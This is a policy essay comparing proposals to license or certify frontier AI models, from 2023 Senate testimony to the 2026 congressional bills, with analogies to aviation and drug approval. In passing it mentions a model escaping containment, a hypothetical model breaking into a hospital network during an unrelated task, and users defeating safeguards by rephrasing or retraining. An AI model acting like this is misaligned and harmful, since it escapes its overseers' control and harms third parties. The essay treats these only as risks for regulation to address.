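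Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, asked for licences that carried standard duties to assess and reduce harm, along with independent audits and limits on systems with unacceptable risks. He estimated that good regulation might cut the chance of a rogue AI, one acting outside human control, by a factor of 100. He did not explain the calculation to the senators, so the figure is best read as a statement of how strongly he felt. He also said that rules would not stop people who ignored them, and he wanted governments to fund research on defences.

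### The argument for checking before release

The witnesses' case, with some help from the earlier scholars, comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Buyers and the public cannot tell by looking at a model whether it is dangerous.
2. Nobody can undo some of the harms that it might cause.
3. Competition rewards the company that releases first.
4. Companies can drop voluntary promises.
5. Therefore someone other than the developer should check the most capable models before release, with the force of law.

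The first premise had wide support in 2023. Amodei said that people could not easily tell whether a system was safe just by talking to it. A polite conversation with a chatbot gives no hint of whether it would help someone plan a poisoning, whereas a customer can see that a ladder wobbles. The harm may also fall on people who never bought the product, so even well-informed buyers would not have enough reason to refuse it.

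The second premise explains why damages and recalls might not be enough. Although a court can order compensation for a defamed professor, it cannot reverse an epidemic, and a company that causes one will go bankrupt long before it has paid the damages. This argument applies only to the gravest harms. For lesser harms, Scherer's liability scheme or a recall may be enough, with less delay.

The evidence on competition was weaker. Marcus blamed the contest between Microsoft's and Google's search engines for rushed products, and Blumenthal compared the industry to a gold rush. Neither measured how much the race had shortened testing, and OpenAI's six months of testing GPT-4 is a counterexample. Still, companies have an incentive to rush, because one that delays a release bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone.

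Later events strengthened the fourth premise. Tech Policy Press reported that Altman, two years after calling for licences, joined other executives in urging the Senate to take a hands-off approach. Relying on goodwill is weak because OpenAI could legally change its position.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the check can also find the danger. Tutt assumed that trials could find it. Amodei said they could not yet do so reliably, and Russell said no one could write the criterion for the worst dangers. A poor test would cause delay and might falsely reassure people. Supporters can reply that a partial check is better than none, which is plausible if the regulator treats a pass as limited evidence and keeps monitoring after release.

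Markus Anderljung, a policy researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and more than 20 co-authors made the argument most fully in *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023. Some of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They identified three features of frontier models that make ordinary product rules a poor fit. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers may miss them until after release. Safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable because users keep finding ways round them. Models also spread quickly once they are published or stolen.

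Anderljung and his co-authors proposed three building blocks. The first was a process for writing safety standards, involving government, industry, academics and others. Initial standards would require companies to assess a model's risks thoroughly before release, submit it to outside experts for scrutiny, use the results to decide whether and how to release it, and keep monitoring it afterwards. The second was visibility. Developers would register and report to the government, so that officials knew what developments to expect and could write suitable rules. The third was enforcement. Companies might regulate themselves at first, but a supervisor with power to punish violations would probably be needed later, and perhaps a licence to develop or release a frontier model.

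The order is sensible because a regulator needs to know what companies are building before it can write good standards, and it needs standards before it can enforce anything. Registration and reporting are also useful while testing is still immature, because neither depends on a reliable test. The paper was cautious about licensing, the most costly part of the plan, and warned that it could slow innovation, concentrate the market and invite regulatory capture.

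### What became of the first wave

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a one-page framework for a law. Under it, an independent oversight body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses, such as facial recognition. Licensed companies would have to manage risks, test models before release and report harmful incidents, and the body could audit them. People harmed by AI would be able to sue. The framework was close to what Altman had requested in May, but Congress never passed a law based on it.

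The two senators tried again in September 2025 with a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It replaced the independent body with a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which already handles nuclear secrets, and covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part before releasing such a model or face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The model would not have to achieve any particular result, so the bill was weaker than the regime Amodei had described. The bill also required the department to draw up a plan for permanent oversight. Congress has not passed this bill either.

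California came closer to such a regulator in February 2024, when State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The bill covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill resembled American car regulation more than the FDA's because companies would have judged their own products, without official approval before release, and the state's attorney general could have sued them if they had been careless.

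Even that bill divided the people who had asked for regulation in 2023. Bengio and Russell supported it. OpenAI opposed it and said that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked the legislature to drop a proposed state agency and limit enforcement in cases where no harm had yet occurred, arguing that nobody knew enough about good safety practice to prescribe it. A year earlier, Amodei had instead responded to the same lack of knowledge by asking for compulsory tests and money to improve them. Lawmakers made many of Anthropic's changes, and the company then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

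The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. He wrote that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He identified a real weakness in thresholds based on computing power, but it is a better reason to widen the bill than to leave the largest models uncovered. A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

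## What do the proposals now on the table contain?

Anthropic supported the state laws that make AI companies publish their safety practices, but in June 2026 it said that publication was no longer enough. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* cited the company's own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws that year, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic argued that governments should have legal authority to block or deter the release of models that pose such risks.

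Most of the plans from the second half of 2026 include a power of this kind. They differ on what an official must show before using it, and on whether the model stays available while the decision is disputed.

### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's (2026) full plan, the Advanced AI Framework, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the July FRONTIER Act, so it is mainly the revenue and spending conditions that keep small companies out. Like ARI, Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capability may eventually make sense.

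The rules would cover four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of the other three worse. Amodei's list for the Senate in 2023 was much longer and included bias, misinformation and copyright. A short list makes a regulator easier to staff and its rules easier to defend in court, though this one leaves out chemical and radiological weapons.

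A covered company would publish a safety framework that names the executive responsible for it. Each time it released a markedly more capable model, it would publish a system card, a document describing what the model can do and how the company tested it. Every six months it would publish a risk report covering the models it sells and any substantially riskier ones it uses only internally. For each of the four risks, the report would describe how the harm might occur, what protections are in place and how much risk remains. Anthropic proposes that these reports should allow a member of the public to reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who knows everything the company knows.

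The company would certify every year that it had followed its safety framework, and would face civil penalties for material misstatements. It would report serious incidents to a government agency within 15 days. Within six months of the law's passage, it would have to start hiring outside evaluators, who would publish their own view of its risk reports.

Anthropic is less definite about blocking, and offers legislators a set of options. In the main one, the agency would look for four kinds of failure:

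1. The company did not complete or publish the required documents.
2. The evaluator was not qualified or not independent.
3. The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
4. The company or the evaluator found that the models in use pose a significant risk of catastrophe, even with their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, bar the company from releasing more models until it fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

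An official can establish the first three failures from documents and interviews, but can establish the fourth only if someone else has found the danger. One of Anthropic's optional safeguards against overreach would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. Under this safeguard, if the developer and the evaluator had both judged a model safe, and an intelligence service then learned that terrorists were using it to design a pathogen, the agency could not act until the developer or the evaluator changed its mind.

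Anthropic had reason to worry about official discretion, as the government's unexplained suspension of Fable 5 in June showed. But the other safeguards in its proposal would protect companies with fewer drawbacks. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and companies could seek fast judicial review of any order.

The framework also gives no figure for a "significant risk", so each evaluator would decide how much risk is too much, and two evaluators could reach opposite results on the same model without either breaking a rule. A number in the statute would not help much while nobody can measure the risk that precisely. Anthropic acknowledges that AI evaluation is a young field and that it is more confident in some proposals than in others.

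Amodei compared AI with aviation in an essay that accompanied the framework, but the framework is more permissive than aviation law and closer to the American rules for cars. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an airliner's design before any airline may carry passengers in it, whereas Anthropic would let a company release a model and give the agency power to intervene afterwards.

### Anthropic's draft bill

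In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. The draft contained the options most favourable to developers. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model and make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to weigh the harm from leaving the model alone.

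ARI's plan would let the government restrict a model before going to court. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay in use until the government won in court, so the public would bear the risk of any delay.

The draft would also have let evaluators certify themselves and given the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. It would still have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. In June Anthropic had said Congress should override state law only if the federal regime was at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework. The draft is hard to reconcile with that condition because of its self-certified evaluators and lack of standards.

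Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research, better than those in the July FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded to the criticism by calling the language on state law "not precise enough" and promising to revise it. Critics took the draft as evidence that Anthropic feared rules against itself more than weak rules for everyone. The June framework is still the better guide to what Anthropic says the law should contain, but the draft shows what the company was prepared to accept from Congress.

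### A regulator on the stockbrokers' model

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The White House has also taken an interest in the FINRA model.

FINRA is a private, non-profit company that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join it, and the firms' fees cover its costs. FINRA writes rules of conduct, sets the exams that brokers must pass, monitors trading and sends examiners into firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees FINRA, approves most of its rules and inspects its work.

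Suppose a broker in Ohio keeps trading in a retired customer's account just to earn commissions. FINRA's examiners spot the pattern in the firm's records, and FINRA's enforcement staff bring a case before a hearing panel, which can fine the broker or bar him from the industry. He can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court, and taxpayers fund very little of the process.

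For AI, the main appeal of a body funded by industry fees is expertise, because it can pay salaries closer to the industry's own. Senator Blumenthal worried in 2023 that companies' scientists would outwit an underfunded agency. A fee-funded body can also revise a technical standard faster than Congress can amend a statute.

But FINRA's power comes from the law, which prevents a broker from resigning and continuing to sell shares to the public. Unless Congress made membership compulsory for AI developers, a company could leave a standards body as easily as it can now leave CAISI's voluntary agreements. A government agency would also have to oversee the body, as the SEC oversees FINRA. In a case brought by Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI body that tried to ban a company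 without government review would probably face the same objection.

A more awkward difference is that only a handful of companies build frontier models. Each would pay a large share of its regulator's costs, so expelling one could leave the regulator short of money, whereas no single broker matters much to FINRA's budget. Those companies would also supply most of the people who know enough to write the rules. FINRA limits this kind of influence by giving public members more seats on its board than industry members. An AI body could do the same, but it would have few qualified outsiders to choose from.

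FINRA's record is mixed. A committee of its board found in 2009 that staff had missed several chances to investigate Allen Stanford's brokerage, part of a fraud that cost investors about $7 billion, despite years of warnings. FINRA also had the easier task, because it was looking for offences that everybody could define, such as theft from clients, while an AI standards body would first have to work out what to look for.

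The White House has moved ahead on outside audits without waiting for a new regulator. Its SI Force, named after the administration's term "super intelligence", has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues reported.

### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

OpenAI wrote the framework described earlier, under which CAISI would test models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

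OpenAI based the case for its plan on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. The company reported early signs of this in current models and expected it to increase competition between companies and between countries. The Institute for Security and Technology, which annotated the plan, regards recursive self-improvement as its central idea and objects that some of the plan's main duties rely on methods that nobody has developed yet.

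There is a reasonable argument for an evaluator without a veto. If the tests are unreliable, a government that blocks every model that fails them will block some safe ones. An evaluation that leads only to a report does less damage when it is wrong, and the results still put pressure on the company. A developer that released a model despite an official warning would struggle to defend itself in court if the predicted harm occurred.

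The argument fails for the worst harms, because a lawsuit would come too late. It also does not explain the rule about deadlines. When the Food and Drug Administration misses its target date for a new drug, the drug stays off the market. Under OpenAI's plan, a delay by the evaluator would favour release, so a company would benefit from an understaffed evaluator. Competitive pressure, which OpenAI expects to grow, would make companies less willing to wait voluntarily.

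In early December Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future".

### How Congress gave up overriding the states

Lawmakers spent much of 2026 arguing about preemption, the power of Congress to bar states from regulating a subject. In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people used the models. Besides safety, the draft covered workforce training, AI literacy and international standards, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

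The draft's critics wanted different things. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen, quoted in Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*, objected that Congress would be taking powers away from the states in exchange for federal tests that did not yet exist. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but wanted Congress to fix it because he judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

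The sponsors then proposed a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains that the bill drops the blanket ban on state rules about development and would override state law only for three specific functions. It would still displace the main frontier safety laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

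Supporters said that companies needed uniform rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, California Democrat Scott Peters contrasted the bill with a patchwork of fifty state laws. Differing state rules can burden a small company badly, but they are less of a problem for the developers this bill was aimed at, which could afford to comply with three state laws on similar subjects.

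The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers into three tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A "large" developer, defined as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years, would also have to register, publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. The "very large" tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and developers in it would also have to submit to licensed private verifiers.

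A company had to meet both financial conditions to move up a tier. A laboratory that raised $8 billion from investors, spent it on training a powerful model, and sold nothing would have to report to the government. It would not need a safety framework or an auditor, because it would have no revenue. Anthropic's June framework would cover the same company, since it requires either revenue or spending.

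The regulator could not have closed this gap on its own, because the bill allowed the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not to lower them. This restriction protects companies from a regulator that keeps extending its own reach. However, if dangerous models become cheaper to train, it would also prevent the regulator from lowering the thresholds to cover them.

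The bill would have let each company choose its own danger thresholds. The company's safety framework had to identify them, and an annual auditor would have checked whether the company kept to them. For the largest developers, verifiers also had to judge whether the framework was good enough, but the bill did not specify how. An organisation applying for a verifier's licence had to propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary had to find every element of the proposal adequate to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.

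A cautious Under Secretary might have licensed nobody on those terms, since no method could yet support such a finding, and a more relaxed one might have licensed everybody. The drafters' approach has the advantage of letting several organisations try different methods instead of fixing one in statute. The Under Secretary could also appoint expert panels for particular dangers, and had to revoke a licence if progress in AI made the holder's methods obsolete.

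By the autumn, calls for stricter rules were growing. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containment, or keeping a model inside the systems where its developer has put it. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Subramanyam was responding to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In their September letter to the Senate, ARI and its allies asked that the government, not companies, set safety standards and that independent audits be compulsory. They wanted Congress to set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

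Senate negotiators were then working on a draft that met part of this request. It would have created a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others, and let the government block unsafe models. But it would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full chamber by mid-September.

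Trahan then revised the FRONTIER Act so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. The bill may have lost its leading Republican, Obernolte, as a result. He has not formally joined the new version, although Trahan says the two are still talking.

### The three bills compared

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and Targeted News Service carried Beyer's announcement of the draft text on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later. The table is based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues, and a dash means they mention no provision on that point.

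| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Regulator | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department, with rule-making powers for CAISI |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
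| Approval needed before release | No, but the government can block a dangerous model | Yes, for advanced models | No general licence, but models must meet standards and the Commerce Secretary can block release |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | — | Yes, set by the government |
| Liability | — | — | Developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties |
| Start | — | — | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |
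| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The revised FRONTIER Act requires the least of companies. Without binding standards, a regulator can require a developer to examine its models and report honestly, but has less basis for telling it how safe a model must be. In the Act's defence, nobody has yet written a good standard for most of these dangers, and a poor one could lead companies to focus on the wrong tests. The government could still block a dangerous model, but it would have to decide without an agreed standard, probably under pressure.

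Schiff's bill has the clearest rule, requiring a licence for each advanced model. Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake. He supported placing independent monitors inside AI companies, as some of the companies had suggested, and wanted the law to require them at every AI company.

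The usual objection to a licence is that it would delay releases, and the delays would be worse if verifiers were scarce. This objection is weaker than it was in 2023, because the executive branch already delays releases. Hashim and colleagues consider the MONITOR Act effectively a formal version of what the Trump administration is doing. A statutory licence could at least come with published criteria and a right of appeal, neither of which Anthropic got when it lost Fable 5. Someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a licensing system cannot leave that decision to the company.

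The SAFE AI Act draft goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before the company used them internally and before release, and the models would have to meet government standards. The outline provides for civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs described the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Maloy, the Republican, welcomed the room it leaves for Utah to set its own safeguards. That room helps explain how such a strict bill won any Republican support, since many conservatives dislike federal control over states more than they dislike regulation.

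The bill's most unusual provision would let CAISI limit the pace of AI development. CAISI could require a company to set limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on what goes into building them, and to maintain a stated level of human oversight. It could use these powers to ban AI research that runs without people. The bill would be the first in the United States to deal directly with recursive self-improvement.

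A limit on inputs is fairly easy to picture because an inspector can count chips and compare the electricity bill with the number in use. A limit on the growth of capabilities needs a unit of measurement, and none has been agreed. A model may improve greatly at programming but hardly at all in biology, and companies often do not know how capable a model will be until they have trained it. CAISI would probably have to rely on inputs and human oversight at first, which would miss a sudden gain from a better algorithm.

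The liability rule would apply even where testing failed. Suppose Heron, the hypothetical model described earlier, passes every evaluation and later breaks into a hospital's network while carrying out an unrelated task. The hospital could still sue the developer. This gives the developer a reason to look for faults that the government's tests do not cover. As with Scherer's 2016 scheme, this incentive weakens once the damage exceeds what the developer could pay.

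The draft's worst flaw is that several generations of models could appear before most of the Act took effect. Some delay is unavoidable because the government must hire evaluators and write standards before it can enforce them. Even the lighter July FRONTIER Act gave officials 180 days to write rules and companies a year to publish their frameworks. The emergency power would cover part of that period, but until the evaluators were in place, the Commerce Secretary would depend on companies, intelligence agencies or chance to learn which model to stop. Congress could shorten the wait by bringing in simpler duties first, such as incident reporting, which does not require a finished test.

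None of the three is likely to pass in its present form. Unfinished bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but a bill will still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Beyer said in November that the SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still asking experts and the relevant committees for advice on the text.

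### A British licensing proposal

Britain's AI Security Institute does much the same work as CAISI. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its staff test frontier models, often before release, under voluntary agreements with companies. One British proposal would make the institute the basis of a licensing regulator, whose permission developers would need.

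Building the regulator from the existing institute would save time, because the institute already employs people who can test a model for dangerous knowledge of biology or skill at hacking, and assembling such a team from nothing could take years. But companies show the institute unfinished models partly because it cannot punish them for what it finds, and they would have reason to be more guarded if it could refuse them a licence. A licensing law would therefore need to give the institute a right of access to models, since companies might become less willing to share them voluntarily.

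Britain also has less power over the companies than the United States does, since most of the leading ones are American. It could keep a model off the British market but could not easily stop a company in California from training one or using it internally. Google DeepMind, based in London, is the main exception.

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The new government repeated the promise in more cautious language that July, but had published no bill by the end of 2025. Chris Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, introduced a private member's bill in March 2025 to create an AI Authority, which would mainly have coordinated existing regulators. Such bills seldom become law without the government's support.

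## Is an AI model enough like a car, an appliance, an aircraft or a drug?

Some differences between an AI model and a car would make certification pointless. Others only require the regulator to use a different test, which may already exist for another certified product.

### Six features compared

A toaster has one purpose, so the laboratory that tests it for shock and fire knows roughly how the owner will use it. A general-purpose AI model can draft contracts, write software and answer questions about chemistry. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study that drew on a meeting of experts in medicine, law and computing, concludes that the safety and effectiveness of such a system are hard to judge because nobody knows its full range of uses. A regulator therefore couldn't certify a model as safe for everything, but it could still test for one particular harm, just as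 a crash test is useful whatever the purpose of the trip.

Car regulators also knew which injuries they were trying to prevent. AI developers can name some hazards in advance, such as help with a pathogen, but there may be others that nobody has imagined. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) warns of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of assuming that the worst harm on record is the worst that can happen. American regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, for instance, but did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. The analogy partly fails here, because a regulator can test for every danger on a list but cannot certify that the list is complete. Car regulators cannot either, but a danger missing from their list kills people one crash at a time, which gives them a chance to notice it.

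Engineers know why steel buckles, so they can use a crash test at 35 miles per hour to estimate what would happen at 30. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models. A model may refuse a dangerous request and then comply when the user rephrases it. Models therefore need a different kind of test, but the analogy with certified products still holds, because regulators can rely on trials when they lack a theory, as Tutt noted of medicines. A drug trial needs many patients, and a test of a model would need a large sample of realistic requests, which is harder to assemble because requests vary more than human bodies do.

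A model is easier to certify than a car in one respect, because every copy of a trained model is identical and a tester needs to examine only one. But developers keep retraining their models, and customers connect them to new tools. Carpenter and Ezell point out that such changes can affect how dangerous a model is, which makes it unclear when a changed model counts as a new product. A regulator could approve one version and require fresh tests after any significant change, much as the FCC may require for a redesigned router. "Significant" would be hard to define, because a little retraining can remove a model's safeguards. Even an unchanged model would need occasional retesting, since better software around it can make it more capable.

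Crash-test engineers assume that drivers want to avoid crashing, but some users of AI models work hard to defeat the safeguards. Cole Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, reported that new methods of doing so were appearing every month. Some product testing already accounts for hostile users. UL, the laboratory that tests appliances, also rates safes by how many minutes they withstand an expert with a specified set of tools. A regulator could similarly rate a model's safeguards by how many hours an expert needs to defeat them. Such a rating would go out of date faster than a safe's, because someone who finds wording that defeats the safeguards can post it online for others to use, while a burglar who cracks one safe must still crack the next.

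Recalls work better for AI models that run only on the company's servers than for cars. The suspension of Fable 5 cut off users worldwide, whereas many owners of recalled cars never get them repaired.

### Models that anyone can download

Recall stops working once a developer publishes a model's weights. Nobody knows who has a copy, users can retrain their copies to remove the safeguards, and no company is watching for misuse. Border controls do not help much either. According to the AI Now Institute, the FDA can have customs officers automatically detain a suspect medicine, but people can download a foreign model without it passing through customs.

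The check before release is then the only one the regulator can count on, and it has to work differently. Salvador would have testers use whatever methods a model's future users will have, which for published weights include retraining. A developer would have to show that the model is unable to help with a pathogen, not just that it refuses, because retraining would remove the refusal.

The White House has been more lenient with such models. Its voluntary vetting plan was to exempt lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, 2026). The exemption is reasonable while those models are too weak to be dangerous, but cost is a poor long-term guide to danger. Salvador cites a 2024 forecast that a level of capability then costing more than $150 million to train would cost about $1 million by 2028.

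Stealing a model has much the same effect as publishing it. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a failed drug can sit on a shelf with little risk that anyone will steal and use it, whereas an unreleased model is a file that people have reason to steal. A regulator that acts only at release would therefore miss part of the danger, which is one reason Salvador wanted official approval before training as well.

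### Aircraft: agreeing on the evidence in advance

A company that wants to sell a new airliner in the United States needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Early in the process, the company and the agency agree on the certification basis, a list of every requirement the design must meet. Most of the requirements come from federal regulations and are very specific. For example, emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing, and a flight attendant must be able to enter the cockpit if the pilots collapse. The agency adds special conditions when a design has a feature that the regulations don't cover. The Airbus A380, a double-decker and the world's largest passenger aircraft, had 32 of them.

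The company next writes a certification plan, which lists the tests or other evidence that would show the aircraft meets each requirement. It then builds prototypes, tests them and submits the data. The FAA checks the work, partly by having its own pilots fly the aircraft, although it delegates some of the checking to the company's employees. After approval the agency can still ground the fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737-9 MAX in early 2024.

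Special conditions are a good reason to look to aviation, because they let officials write rules for a novel design without waiting for Congress. Salvador adapted the whole procedure for AI, with an imaginary Federal AI Administration in charge. The hypothetical Heron would go through five phases:

1. **Planning.** The company reports how much computing power it intends to use. Above 10²⁶ operations, Heron enters the process.
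2. **Before training.** The company applies for permission to train. It describes the design, the data, the timetable, the safety measures and the security of its data centres, and forecasts how capable Heron will be at set points during training.
3. **Training.** Officials compare Heron with the forecasts. If it already matches the best existing models a third of the way through and is still improving fast, they can order a pause. Meanwhile the agency and the company write the certification basis and the test plan.
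4. **Showing compliance.** The company runs the tests. The agency gets full access to the model, including its weights, and repeats a sample of the tests, preferably without telling the company which ones. If satisfied, it issues a document listing the permitted conditions of release.
5. **After release.** The company reports incidents and helps retest Heron with the latest methods. Inspectors visit, and the agency can suspend or revoke the approval.

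The forecasts are a clever part of the design because they give companies good reason to be accurate. A company that predicts too much capability must pay for security it does not need, and one that predicts too little risks a pause in training.

Salvador also graded a dozen obstacles by how serious they were. A secret training run was a minor worry because so few data centres could host one. Five obstacles needed much more work:

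- stopping a company from secretly using an unapproved model, especially internally
- writing a complete list of requirements
- finding tests that prove a model meets each requirement
- keeping the computing threshold useful as training gets cheaper
- avoiding delays that would cost the United States its lead in AI

The list of requirements and the tests are the most important parts of type certification. The FAA can require ten minutes of emergency lighting because engineers understand evacuations. It can also cap the expected number of casualties from a commercial space launch at 0.0001, or one casualty in 10,000 launches. Nobody can calculate such a figure for Heron. A government that copied the whole procedure would still not know which requirements to put in the certification basis.

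The FAA's record is also not quite as good as Salvador's main statistic suggests. Salvador counts only two deaths in American commercial aviation from 2010 until the time of writing, but that leaves out the 346 people who died when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The FAA had certified the design after Boeing misled it about the flight-control software.

Salvador's timetable is also out of date. Salvador assumed that a developer would release a new generation of models every one to two years, which is much slower than the pace in 2026. The agency could recheck only what had changed since the last approved version, if it had a way to decide which changes matter.

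### Drugs: proving safety and benefit for a stated use

In May 2026 the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that officials were considering a process to release AI models only after they were proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). By July the administration's outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, was ruling out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

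Hassett's comparison implies more than a safety test, because a company must also show that its drug works. The company first studies a compound's dose and toxicity in the laboratory and in animals, and needs the FDA's permission before giving it to people. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II and III trials measure safety and effectiveness in patients. Before these trials, the company and the agency agree on end points, the measurements that will count as success, such as longer survival or a smaller tumour. The FDA then spends six to ten months deciding whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the disease named on the label.

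That final judgment has no good equivalent for a general-purpose model. A cancer drug can cause serious harm and still deserve approval, because untreated cancer is worse. The AI Now Institute argues that AI policy has concentrated on harms and neglected the evidence of benefits needed to compare the two. A trial could measure both for a program that reads X-rays, but a trial of Heron would have to cover every job it might do. Verifiers under the July FRONTIER Act would have faced the same problem.

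Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell call any system that combines compulsory tests with an official veto "approval regulation". The combination is stronger than either part alone. A company tests its product the way the regulator wants because it needs the regulator's consent, and it avoids cheating because most of its future profits depend on products the same regulator has yet to approve. This incentive should work well on AI developers, whose models go out of date even faster than drugs lose their patents.

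Approval also needs the right conditions around it. The table lists the six that Carpenter and Ezell found in medicine and shows how frontier AI compares.

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear thing to approve | A molecule | A model that developers and customers keep changing |
| Identifiable companies | A named sponsor submits each drug | A few leading developers, but cheaper training could add many more |
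| Tests that measure the risk | Long experience with known harms, such as liver damage | Tests without common standards, and harms that nobody has foreseen |
| Visible testing | Registered trials involving outside doctors and statisticians | Tests on a company's own computers, with patchy disclosure |
| Visible development | Drugs are hard to sell outside the health system | Large training runs are hard to hide, but later changes are not |
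| Supporting institutions | Doctors, insurers and courts | Few so far |

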